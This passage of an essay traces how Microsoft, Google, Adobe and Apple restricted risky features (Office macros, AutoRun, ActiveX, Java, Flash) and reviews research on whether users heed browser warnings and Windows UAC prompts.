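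Szappanos (2014), in *VBA is not dead!*, dates the default-off setting to Office 2007, perhaps because earlier versions disabled only unsigned macros. In both accounts, macro viruses became rare during these years. Szappanos, a researcher at the security company Sophos, considered them practically extinct for about five years and credited mostly improvements in Office. An observer in 2012 could reasonably have called the restriction a success.

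However, the default had become easier to override. Office 2003 users had to find the security level in a menu. Office 2010 still kept macros off by default, but it put a button above the document that enabled them for that file with one click. This is a form of the drift that political scientists describe in old laws, except that Microsoft caused it by redesigning the override.

Attackers began to use the button in early 2014. Szappanos examined 74 Word documents whose macros downloaded other malicious software, such as programs for stealing banking details. Some showed a blurred financial report and told the reader to enable macros to see it clearly, with an arrow pointing to where to click. The code was crude, and much of the work went into the lure. One creator, recorded in the files as "tps", had apparently revised the same document 91 times. Researchers have since run experiments on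 how readily people click through warnings, but the attackers' continued use of the method was already strong evidence that people did.

In March 2016, Microsoft gave employers a stricter option, a setting that blocked macros in high-risk cases such as documents from the internet. Microsoft acknowledged in *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* that infections were still rising. CIO's *Microsoft adds macros lockdown feature in Office 2016* reported that users could not bypass the setting once an administrator had turned it on. But it was off by default, and Sophos' *Office macro security* points out that small businesses and home users had difficulty turning it on. For six years, the block was therefore least common among the people who most struggled to recognise a malicious document.

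### How Office decides whether to run a macro

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block macros from the internet by default in the Windows versions of Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to files from untrusted places, such as websites or outside emails. The tag records the file's origin as a number, with 3 meaning the internet.

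Suppose a supplier emails an accounts clerk a spreadsheet with a macro that fills in an invoice. Windows adds the mark when the clerk downloads the file. When the clerk opens it, Office goes through a series of checks, which Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out, and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, a folder exempted from the check, the macro runs.
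2. If the macro has a valid signature from a publisher that the computer already trusts, it runs.
3. If the clerk's employer has set a policy on these macros, Office follows the policy and either runs the macro or blocks it.
4. If the clerk had clicked "Enable Content" in this same file before the new default arrived, the macro runs, because Office still trusts the file.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macro and displays a warning with a "Learn More" button.

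Before the change, the clerk's last step was to click "Enable Content". The clerk must now right-click the saved file, open its Properties and tick "Unblock", which removes the mark. This takes a few seconds for someone who knows how. But a person who clicks whatever button appears will no longer start the macro, and an attacker has to guide the victim through several unfamiliar steps outside the document. An employer can also set a policy that removes this override.

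The restriction is narrower than its name suggests because it applies only to files with the mark. A macro that someone writes on their own computer still works as before, and so do many that circulate inside a company. Files that OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, synchronises to a computer have no mark, and neither do files on a memory stick in the older FAT32 format. These exceptions helped Microsoft avoid breaking ordinary office work, but they also meant that if an attacker could deliver a document without the mark, the user would see only the old one-click warning.

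### The rollback of July 2022

Microsoft began rolling out the macro block on 12 April 2022 to volunteers who test early versions of Office, and then started to extend it to ordinary users. In early July it told administrators, "Based on feedback, we're rolling back this change," in a notice quoted by ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). A few days later it said the rollback was temporary. By 20 July it had announced that the block would return, and the new rollout started on 27 July.

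The company attributed the pause to usability and rewrote its instructions for users and administrators to explain, for example, what to do about files on a shared network drive. The published account mentions no new exception and no return of the "Enable Content" button. Users lost the protection for a few weeks, but the restriction apparently came back as strong as before. In 2000, by contrast, Microsoft responded to complaints by changing the Outlook update itself.

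The feedback may have resembled the comments under the announcement. One customer, whose whole business was producing Excel reports for clients, heard from them about the block every day and called it one of the most frustrating features Microsoft had forced on users. Another company had bought a certificate to sign its macros so that clients' IT departments would trust its financial model. Both had built their business on Excel and could not easily leave, which fits Anderson's point about lock-in. A vendor with locked-in customers can impose a restriction and let them pay to adapt.

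Many large organisations got the block later because they receive new Office features on a slower schedule. It reached organisations on monthly updates on 11 October 2022 and those on twice-yearly updates on 10 January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher, its page-layout program, in February 2023 and to Project, its planning program, in August 2024. The change doesn't apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web. In its announcement, Microsoft also promised the block for versions that customers buy once, such as Office 2016 and 2019, but its list of release dates doesn't include them.

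### Why the block came in 2022

Microsoft gave ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the victim pays, as the main reason. Its announcement described attacks that were crippling governments and businesses. There was good evidence that macros contributed. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware in early 2022 started with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. The share for macros alone was lower.

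Ransomware doesn't fully explain the timing, since macro attacks had already been a serious problem for eight years. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* found it unclear why Microsoft acted when it did, and the company declined to comment. No single outbreak preceded the decision as ILOVEYOU had preceded the Outlook update. There is also no sign that Microsoft had started paying for its customers' losses.

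The 2016 setting that let employers block macros from the internet probably made the decision easier. A Microsoft engineering director said that many customers had followed the company's advice to block these macros, so by 2022 Microsoft had years of experience with what broke and how firms coped. This partly fits the prediction that restrictions do best among buyers who can judge safety, because large employers had the block first. But the prediction also implies that the block would remain an option for specialists, and Microsoft made it the default for consumers who had not asked for it.

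How much customers valued each feature may explain much of the difference between the two cases. People seldom needed to email each other programs, and could use a shared folder when they did, but macros were part of daily work. Sinofsky had defended macros in 2000 by pointing to the millions of people who customised Office and the hundreds of companies that built products on it. The Mark of the Web let Microsoft block macros from strangers without disabling those in a firm's own spreadsheets, which made the restriction much less disruptive for customers.

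### Where the attackers went

Attackers began changing their methods before most users had the block. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that macro use in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The main rollout began only in late July. Proofpoint, which sells email security, attributes the fall to Microsoft's announcements. This is plausible because criminals who expect to lose a method have reason to test replacements early.

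Other events could account for some of the decline. Excel has a second, older macro language, which Microsoft disabled by default in January 2022, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022). Large criminal groups also affect the numbers. Use of the older macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet, a widespread malicious program, sent more campaigns that month. The group's activity dropped again in April.

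Proofpoint's researchers analysed campaigns by hand and counted each campaign once, whatever its size. Their figures show which methods attackers chose against Proofpoint's customers, but not how many people received the messages or how many computers the attackers infected.

Campaigns using shortcut files increased by 1,675% over the same period. A Windows shortcut, or LNK file, normally opens a program or folder, but it can also run a command that downloads malicious software. That is almost 18 times as many campaigns, though the starting number could have been small, since growth from four campaigns to 71 would give the same percentage. The timing of the increase is more informative than its size, because at least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcuts after February 2022, the month of Microsoft's announcement.

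Attackers also hid files inside containers such as ISO files, which hold a copy of a whole disc. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document inside, so Office treated the document as a local file and offered the old "Enable Content" button to anyone who opened it. Attackers could also avoid macros altogether by putting a shortcut or a program in the container. Use of ISO files rose by more than 150%.

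By early 2023, macros had almost disappeared from Proofpoint's campaign data, and no single method had replaced them. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying old file types and unusual sequences of steps, and copying one another within weeks when something worked. The block had taken away an easy, dependable method, and they had to spend time finding others.

A later kind of attack, which security companies call ClickFix, uses no malicious document, so Office's macro block has no effect on it. These attacks became common from 2024. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human, and copies a command to the clipboard. It tells the visitor to press a few keys, paste some text and press Enter, which makes Windows run the command. Like the blurred reports of 2014, the page gives people a believable reason to follow instructions, but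 the attackers no longer depend on a button that Microsoft can remove.

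## How were AutoRun, ActiveX, Java and Flash restricted?

Macros let a document run code, AutoRun did the same for discs and USB sticks, and plugins did it for web pages. Microsoft offered its AutoRun restriction to users of older Windows versions as an optional download for more than 17 months, then installed it automatically, so the option and the default can be compared unusually directly. Plugins also differ from macros in that a browser maker often imposed the restriction and another company lost the feature.

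### How Conficker used AutoRun

Microsoft introduced AutoRun in Windows 95 (Mann, 2009, *Microsoft rethinks AutoPlay to counter growing threat of malware*). When someone inserted a disc, Windows read a small file on it called autorun.inf and started the program named in that file. For example, the CD that came with a printer could open its own installer. Windows XP expanded this with AutoPlay, a menu of options for opening a disc or USB stick, and autorun.inf could add entries to the menu.

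A virus can copy itself onto a USB stick, though not onto a factory-made CD, and add an autorun.inf file so that the next computer starts the virus. InternetNews' *Do You Know Where That USB Drive Has Been?* (April 2008) reported that attackers were doing this and compared it to the viruses people once passed around on floppy disks.

The Conficker worm appeared later in 2008 and made the problem much better known. Haller (2009) writes in *Windows 7 Autoplay* that it tricked people into thinking they were opening a USB stick to look at its folders. Some worms of this kind added an entry labelled "Open folder to view files" to the menu that AutoPlay used to ask for the user's permission. Choosing that entry installed the worm.

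In January 2009, US-CERT's *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* warned that Microsoft's instructions for turning AutoRun off did not fully work. Even with the setting that was supposed to cover every type of drive, Windows could still run a program when someone clicked a drive's icon. Microsoft sent out a correction in late February.

That month, a commentator in Virus Bulletin (2009), a publication for antivirus specialists, doubted that asking users first would help much, because many would start the malicious program anyway. The commentator wanted Microsoft to end AutoRun for programs on any writable storage.

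### From optional download to default

In April 2009, Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would no longer offer AutoRun programs from USB sticks. Christopher, who wrote the announcement for the company's security team, cited a marked increase in abuse of AutoRun since the start of the year and named Conficker as the best-known example. People could still open a stick and start a program on it themselves.

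CDs and DVDs kept AutoRun because, according to Christopher, malicious software generally could not spread through discs it could not write to. People could burn a malicious program onto a blank disc, but Shostack (2011) noted in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* that people burned discs less often than they plugged in USB sticks, and that Microsoft had not seen attackers use this method. The exemption also suited software companies because their installers on disc continued to work.

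The restriction left a gap, however, because some USB sticks identify themselves to Windows as CD drives. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) acknowledged that these sticks would still work as before. Datamation's *Securing Windows Autorun Autoplay good method vs bad method* describes an LG phone that also presented itself as a CD drive, to make it easier to copy music. Shostack reports that companies that needed AutoRun built this trick into their devices, so the gap also made the restriction easier for Microsoft's partners to accept.

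Haller had more to lose from the change because he developed PortableApps, a collection of programs that people carry on a USB stick and use on any computer. He objected that the change made such programs harder to start and did nothing about malicious discs, and he proposed allowing digitally signed programs instead.

Microsoft released the same restriction for Windows XP and Vista on 25 August 2009 (Hasse, 2009, *AutoPlay Windows 7 behavior backported*). At first it was available only from Microsoft's download site, so people had to know about it and install it themselves. On 8 February 2011 Microsoft began delivering it through automatic updates. A week later, *News of AutoRun's Death Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Sean, 2011) reported that Windows XP still listed the update as optional, so many computers would not install it. Microsoft blamed a miscommunication. From 22 February, most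 computers with automatic updates needed no action from the user, according to a security notice that Microsoft first published in 2009 and kept updating (Microsoft, 2009).

According to Shostack, the delay was partly because AutoRun worked as Microsoft had designed it, so the company did not regard it as a security flaw and did not want to turn it off "without a conversation". Its partners had concerns about the change. Microsoft's Jerry Bryant later told The Register, for *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*, that the company had waited until the industry agreed. Customers could still choose the old behaviour, but they now had to download a tool to restore it, whereas previously those who did not want it had to turn it off.

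### Infections before and after the default

By May 2011, the rate of infection by malware that used AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The rate is the number of infections per computer scanned by Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which ran on more than 600 million computers a month. Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011) explain in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 11* that the tool counts infected computers and excludes attacks that antivirus software blocked.

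The tool could not detect how each infection had happened. Conficker could also spread by guessing passwords and by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008. To estimate how common each method was, Faulhaber and colleagues divided Conficker infections equally among four routes: USB sticks, network drives, passwords and the flaw. They estimated that AutoRun accounted for 43% of infections by the 27 most common families of malicious software in the first half of 2011. The equal division is a convenient assumption, and the true share could be quite different.

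The timing still suggests that the automatic update made a large difference. Infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, when the optional update had been available for ten months, and were down to a little over 400,000 in May 2011. They probably did not fall steadily between those dates, at least on XP. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports that the rate on XP fell by 62% between January and May 2011. If May's rate was also 59% below the 2010 rate, then January's was about 8% above the 2010 rate, so XP had seen no lasting improvement before Microsoft made the restriction a default.

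The automatic update reached far more people. According to Faulhaber and colleagues, over 500 million computers had installed it since February. Computers that already had antivirus protection also benefited indirectly, because attempts to infect them fell as soon as Microsoft released the update. Holly Stewart of Microsoft compared this to a reduction in second-hand smoke. Bryant attributed the drop to fewer infected computers trying to spread the worms.

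This helps explain why the optional version achieved so little. People who look for security updates are probably more careful than average, and a worm can keep spreading through everyone else's computers. Varian observed that people will pay much less to protect others than to protect themselves, and the default did not require them to make that choice.

Prince (2011), in *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms*, reports that XP users had been almost ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one of these worms. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Windows 7 had other security improvements and its users may have behaved differently.

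Conficker was still on 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, after the change, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Conficker Worm Remains Ongoing Threat* (2012). Microsoft (2012) found that it persisted inside companies through weak and stolen passwords, and that its guesses included "admin" and "12345". The change had closed one of the worm's routes but left this one open. This was not quite displacement, because Conficker could already guess passwords and nobody had released a new version of it for years. In the second half of 2012, average infections by Conficker and AutoRun worms were more than a third lower than in 2011, but attacks through websites were still causing problems, eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising* reports. Some attackers may have switched from USB sticks to websites, though web attacks were growing for other reasons too.

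### ActiveX in the browser and in Office

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996 to let web pages use small Windows programs called controls. Internet Explorer downloaded and installed the controls itself, as Softpedia's *Microsoft Abandons the Technology That Made Internet Explorer So Easy to Hack* explains. For example, a computer maker's support page could use a control to install updates on a customer's machine. But an attacker could offer a malicious control or use a legitimate one from a malicious page. If the computer maker did not restrict its update control to its own website, another site might be able to use it to install harmful software.

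Internet Explorer 7, released in 2006, disabled most ActiveX controls until the user approved them. Microsoft's *Controlling ActiveX in Internet Explorer* says that about 60 controls, including Flash, were exempt because their makers had designed them for use by any website. eWeek's *A Slow Death for ActiveX?* suggests that Microsoft may have been helping customers avoid ActiveX because they had asked for this help and could now switch to Firefox, a rival browser. If so, competition strengthened the restriction.

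Will Dormann, an analyst at CERT/CC, called for the next version of Internet Explorer to disable ActiveX by default, according to OSNews' *ActiveX in IE 8*. The same page includes the objection that many companies' internal websites depended on ActiveX. In 2009 Microsoft chose a milder measure for Internet Explorer 8. The browser showed a warning the first time a control loaded on a site other than the one that had installed it. Microsoft had found that most developers did not tie their controls to a particular site.

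One apparent restriction on ActiveX came from a patent case and had nothing to do with safety. *An update on the IE ActiveX change from Mike Nash* (Nash, 2006) told customers that they would have to click on some controls before using them, because Eolas Technologies and the University of California had sued Microsoft over a patent. The parties settled in 2007, and Microsoft removed the extra click for everyone in April 2008. A user who didn't know about the patent could have mistaken the removal for Microsoft lowering its security standards.

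In 2015 Microsoft left ActiveX out of its new browser, Edge (*A break from the past, part 2*, 2015). Microsoft said that HTML5 had greatly reduced the need for such controls, as quoted in CIO's *Microsoft nixes ActiveX add-on technology in new Edge browser*. HTML5, a version of the standard language for web pages, lets browsers play video and show animations without a plugin. Microsoft had taken 19 years after introducing ActiveX to release a browser without it. Even then, businesses that still needed ActiveX could get around the restriction by using Internet Explorer 11, which Microsoft continued to support.

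Microsoft waited longer to restrict ActiveX controls in Office documents. Until 2024, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Visio asked users whether to enable the controls. Microsoft (2024) told administrators that Office 2024 would disable them by default from its release in October, and that the subscription version, Microsoft 365, would do the same from April 2025. Patel (2025) explained in *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365* that attackers could persuade people to enable dangerous controls under the old setting. Microsoft had already removed the one-click override for macros from the internet in 2022.

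The new override is harder to reach but broader. Users must go through several menus to the Trust Center, where Office keeps its security settings. Microsoft warns that the change applies to every file in all four programs, whereas unblocking a macro affects a single file. If someone changes the setting to use one old spreadsheet, Office will again show only a prompt when a stranger's document contains controls.

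### Java and the end of NPAPI

Java is a programming language, and its browser plugin ran small Java programs called applets inside web pages. Banks used applets for tasks such as logging in, and employers used them in internal systems. Unlike ActiveX, the plugin was supposed to keep untrusted applets away from the user's files, but attackers found flaws that let applets escape. Faulhaber and colleagues report that attacks on Java made up between a third and a half of all the exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) Microsoft detected in each quarter from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Java attacks were the largest group of exploits, but exploits of every kind accounted for only about 6% of infections in the same report's analysis.

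Browser makers imposed many of the restrictions. Java in Google's Chrome browser relied on NPAPI, a 1990s interface that allowed many plugins to run inside browsers. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) called NPAPI a leading cause of crashes and security incidents, and announced that Chrome would stop supporting it. Google removed support in stages, which The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation* describes for developers.

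| Date | Change in Chrome | How a user could still run a plugin |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Blocks most NPAPI plugins, but exempts the most popular | Click to accept |
| July 2014 | Makes the block harder to get past | Right-click a puzzle-piece icon to run it once, or allow the site through an icon in the address bar |
| January 2015 | Ends the exemptions | The same |
| April 2015 | Turns NPAPI off by default | Change an advanced setting, or have an administrator set a policy |
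| September 2015 | Removes NPAPI | Use another browser |

Google had hoped to finish before the end of 2014, depending on how many people still used the plugins. VentureBeat's *Google Chrome will block all Netscape Plugin API plugins in January* attributes the later date to usage falling more slowly than Google had hoped. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) gives the percentage of Chrome users who launched each plugin in a given month.

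| Plugin | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 | Relative fall over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Facebook | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 50% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

Java did not benefit from the exemptions because Chrome already blocked it for security reasons (The Next Web, 2013). Even so, 7.2% of users ran it in May 2014. By October, three months after Chrome made the block harder to bypass, Java use had fallen by almost half. Over the same months, use of Silverlight, an exempt Microsoft plugin for video and other interactive content, fell by only about a sixth. Chrome's change probably contributed to Java's decline, but websites were also abandoning Java, and use of Unity, an exempt plugin for games,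 fell by nearly 40%.

Google restricted the plugins in Chrome while people still wanted them. In October 2014, more than a tenth of Chrome users launched Silverlight, and some of them could have moved to a browser that supported it. However, Google had given developers two years' notice and a list of alternatives. For example, Facebook and Google Talk used plugins for video calls, which browsers were becoming able to handle themselves.

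Google's self-interest doesn't explain the removal very well, because it affected two of Google's own plugins, Talk and Earth, as well as Microsoft's Silverlight. Google stood to gain from fewer crashes in Chrome, as the argument about platform owners implies, but it also had to deal with its own affected plugins.

Oracle, which had owned Java since 2010, announced in January 2016 that it would retire the browser plugin. Chrome had already removed support for the plugin and other browser makers planned to do the same, so it would have worked in fewer and fewer browsers.

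### Why Flash outlasted the other plugins

Adobe's Flash plugin provided video and online games for decades, according to *Adobe bidding Flash farewell in 2020* (2017). Websites also used it for animations and advertisements. Flaws in the plugin let attackers run malicious code on a visitor's computer by putting a specially made Flash file on a web page. Faulhaber and colleagues report that attacks on Flash increased more than 40-fold between the first and second quarters of 2011, after the discovery of two new flaws, though other kinds of exploit were still more common.

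Browser makers repeatedly exempted Flash from limits they placed on other plugins. Internet Explorer 7 ran some controls, including Flash, without asking the user. In 2013 Mozilla planned to make Firefox require a click before running any plugin except the current version of Flash. Google's removal of NPAPI did not affect the copy of Flash in Chrome, which used a different interface. When Microsoft dropped ActiveX from Edge, it built Flash into the browser, according to eTeknix's *Microsoft Edge Browser to Ditch ActiveX*. Building Flash in had some security benefit, because the browser maker could update it without waiting for users to act. But the main reason for the exemptions was surely that so many websites needed Flash.

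The restrictions on Flash came mostly after websites had alternatives. In late 2016, Chrome began using HTML5 by default where a site offered it and asking users before running Flash on most other sites. In July 2017, Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing the plugin at the end of 2020. Chrome turned Flash off by default in 2019, and in January 2021 Adobe made recent versions of the plugin block Flash content.

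Adobe planned its announcement with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and gave customers more than three years to prepare. Adobe said that HTML5 and two newer technologies, WebGL for graphics and WebAssembly for running programs at high speed, had become viable alternatives. It did not mention attacks on Flash as a reason. Adobe could also afford to retire the plugin, because it gave it away and earned money from the tools people used to make animations. The announcement recommended one of these tools, Adobe Animate, for making HTML5 content.

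Flash has stayed removed except in some old business systems, but this is weak evidence that restrictions last under commercial pressure, because by 2021 browser makers had little to gain from bringing it back. People could still get the video and games they wanted, and browser makers could fix flaws in Flash's replacement themselves.

### The iPhone without Flash

Apple took a much greater commercial risk when it released the first iPhone in June 2007. The phone's browser did not run Flash or any other plugin, although much of the web's video and many of its games required Flash. Neither users nor employers had a setting to turn it on. This is the clearest example among these cases of a company withholding a popular capability in a competitive market. It also counts against the prediction that vendors keep features open until customers find it hard to switch, since Apple had only just started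 selling phones.

Adobe released Flash for Android phones in 2010, and some manufacturers advertised it as a reason to choose their devices over Apple's. Apple kept its restriction on Flash, and iPhone sales continued to grow each year.

eWeek's *Adobe Phasing Out Flash Player, Will End Support in 2020* (2017) describes Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, as one of the first and most vocal opponents of Flash. In his April 2010 open letter, *Thoughts on Flash*, he gave six reasons for excluding it. Only one concerned security, and it also covered crashes and poor performance. He also argued that Adobe alone controlled Flash, that Flash drained batteries, that many Flash sites assumed the visitor had a mouse, and that people could already watch most web video in another format. The reason he considered most important was that developers who used Adobe's tools to make iPhone apps would depend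 on Adobe to support Apple's new features.

Apple had a financial motive that the letter did not list. Its App Store, which opened in July 2008, took 30% of the price of each paid app, and free Flash games in the browser would have competed with those apps. The store opened a year after the iPhone went on sale, so this motive is unlikely to fully explain the original decision, but it gave Apple a good reason not to reverse it.

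A second rule helps separate these motives. In April 2010 Apple banned apps that developers had made in Flash and converted to run on the iPhone. These apps would not have needed a Flash plugin, and Apple would have reviewed them like any others, so the security problems of Flash in the browser could not justify the ban. The ban did fit Jobs's wish to keep Adobe from coming between Apple and its developers. Apple dropped the rule in September, after the European Commission began investigating it, but continued to exclude Flash from the browser.

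The browser restriction therefore probably had several causes. Security was a legitimate one, as the surge in attacks in 2011 illustrates, but Apple would have had reasons to exclude Flash even if it had been perfectly secure. Those other reasons may have made the restriction more durable. A company that restricts a feature only for safety has to weigh safety against lost sales, whereas Apple could also expect some benefits for battery life and its app business.

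HTML5 only partly explains why Apple could keep Flash off the iPhone, because browsers in 2007 could not yet replace most of what Flash did. Other advantages sustained the restriction for its first few years. Apple filled the most obvious gap with a separate YouTube app, and later with games from the App Store. People also bought the iPhone for many other reasons, and most owners could use Flash on a computer at home.

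The restriction then helped create a substitute for Flash, because as the number of iPhones grew, websites had more reason to offer video and other content without it. Adobe stopped developing Flash for mobile browsers in November 2011, about 17 months after releasing it for Android, and said that HTML5 was the best solution for them. Two years later, Google cited the absence of NPAPI on mobile devices as a sign that the web was ready to do without it on computers. The maker of a less popular phone might have had to allow Flash, because websites would have had little reason to rebuild their pages for that phone's users.

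## Do people heed security warnings and permission prompts?

Many of the restrictions on macros and plugins left the final decision to the user, through prompts such as whether to enable a document's content or run a control. After the ILOVEYOU worm, Microsoft's Outlook team decided that its warning dialog had failed, and many security specialists came to assume that nearly everyone clicks through warnings. But in later measurements, some browser warnings stopped more than nine visits in ten, while one stopped fewer than a third.

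### Browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox

In early laboratory studies, participants usually clicked through more than half of the warnings they saw. But in one of these studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead measured what people did on their own computers. It used data that Chrome and Firefox collect from users who agree to share it, covering more than 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013.

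The study covered three types of full-page warning. Malware warnings appear before sites that spread malicious software, and phishing warnings before sites that imitate a bank or other business to steal passwords. Both browsers identified these sites using a list that Google maintains, which was almost always right. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right site. Someone on a café's wireless network may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has just let a certificate expire. The table gives the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

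| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

False alarms probably explain much of the difference between SSL warnings and the other two types. Someone who has seen several SSL warnings on harmless sites has some reason to doubt the next one.

The gap between the browsers is harder to explain. For malware, it arose partly because Chrome warned about a whole page if, for example, one advertisement on it came from a site listed for malware. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed no warning. People who trusted the page may not have believed Chrome's warning.

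For SSL warnings, the click-through rates in Chrome and Firefox differed by 37 percentage points, partly because of how the browsers worked. Chrome did not let users click through the warning on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, and the study excluded these warnings from its rates. Firefox users could click through on most of those sites but probably seldom did, which lowered Firefox's rate. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

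Firefox also saved a user's decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site but visits a second one nine times despite the warning. Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings, or 90%, while Firefox would record one in two, or 50%, for the same behavior.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, tested the effect of design by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. These users clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. After allowing for an extra Firefox dialog that the copy left out, the researchers estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the difference between the two browsers' click-through rates. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning did not reduce click-through.

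Users also showed signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings for the most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, but only 57.4% of those for an expired certificate. They dismissed the more common warning faster, too. Repetition may have worn down their attention, but sites with an unrecognised issuer trigger the warning on every visit, so people may have learned that a particular site was harmless.

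All of these figures come from volunteers. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people who agree to share data may also be more likely than most to click through dialogs, which would mean the true rates were lower. Firefox's SSL figure is the least certain because it is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions.

### Safer choices without better understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. The new version replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about what attackers might steal. The safe choice was now a bright blue button. To continue, people had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

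SecurityWeek reports that in a field experiment with a new warning design, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 31% to 58%. After Google released the design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. But in surveys with 7,537 responses, most people still didn't understand the threat. The researchers also worried that some people had turned back because they hadn't noticed that the "Advanced" option led to the site.

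The redesign therefore changed what people did much more than what they knew. A vendor can use these methods to protect its users, but a company that wanted more approvals could also use them, by making "Allow" the bright button and hiding the option to refuse.

### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista in 2007. Its prompts interrupted people during ordinary work, whereas browser warnings appear only occasionally. Most home users had an administrator account, which before Vista let any program they started change the whole system. Vista started programs with limited rights. If a program needed more, for instance to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve.

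In October 2008, Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, published data on Windows Vista's permission prompts in *User Account Control*. During Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, with each session lasting until they logged off or 24 hours passed. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update.

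A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. Most prompts appear because the user has just chosen to install or change something, so "yes" is usually the right answer. If 1% of prompts came from malicious programs, a perfectly careful person would still approve the other 99%. Better evidence comes from a laboratory study that Fathi describes, in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi was concerned that people were approving out of habit.

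The prompts did affect software companies. In Vista's early months, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered them. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, as developers changed programs that had required administrator rights unnecessarily. Russinovich (2009) explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that Microsoft's main aim was to get more software working without these rights. Irritating prompts gave developers a reason to make this change, even if the people clicking "Continue" gained little from them.

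### How complaints changed the default

Users blamed Microsoft for the irritation. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports that dislike of the prompts had forced the company to reduce their number even before Vista's release. Complaints continued afterwards, and one person told Microsoft they disliked having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". Apple, the company's main rival in home computers, turned the security feature into a selling point for its own products by mocking the prompts in a television advertisement, which Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008) describes.

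Windows Vista let users keep all prompts or turn them all off, and it made the off setting hard to find. Windows 7 offered four settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the new default asked for approval when other companies' programs tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Windows' own components had caused about 40% of the prompts, so Microsoft could remove many prompts without exempting other companies' software.

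DeVaan (2009), in *Update on UAC*, defended the new default by comparing two groups testing an early version of Windows 7. Half had the new default and half had the full set of prompts. Microsoft found that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session. About 15% of sessions with the full set had more than two, compared with 4% of sessions with the new default. The groups had similar rates of malware infection.

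That result suggests the prompts Microsoft removed had protected few people, but it comes from Microsoft itself, and DeVaan doesn't give the size of the groups. If infections were rare in both groups, the test could easily have missed a difference. Russinovich also acknowledges reports that other programs could exploit the exemption for Windows' own components to gain administrator rights without a prompt.

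Some users then complained that Microsoft had gone too far. Under the new default, a malicious program already running on the computer could turn UAC off without the user's approval. Commenters under DeVaan's article asked for one more prompt when UAC's own settings were changed, and pointed out that people would rarely see this prompt. Microsoft had resisted, but Prince (2009) reported in eWeek on 6 February that the company had agreed to add it.

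Microsoft refused another popular request, made since Vista's test versions, to let users exempt programs they used every day. Russinovich sympathised, but expected developers to add their own programs to the exemption list during installation instead of fixing them. Microsoft therefore agreed to prompt users less often, but kept the part of the restriction that put pressure on developers.

### When ignoring a warning is rational

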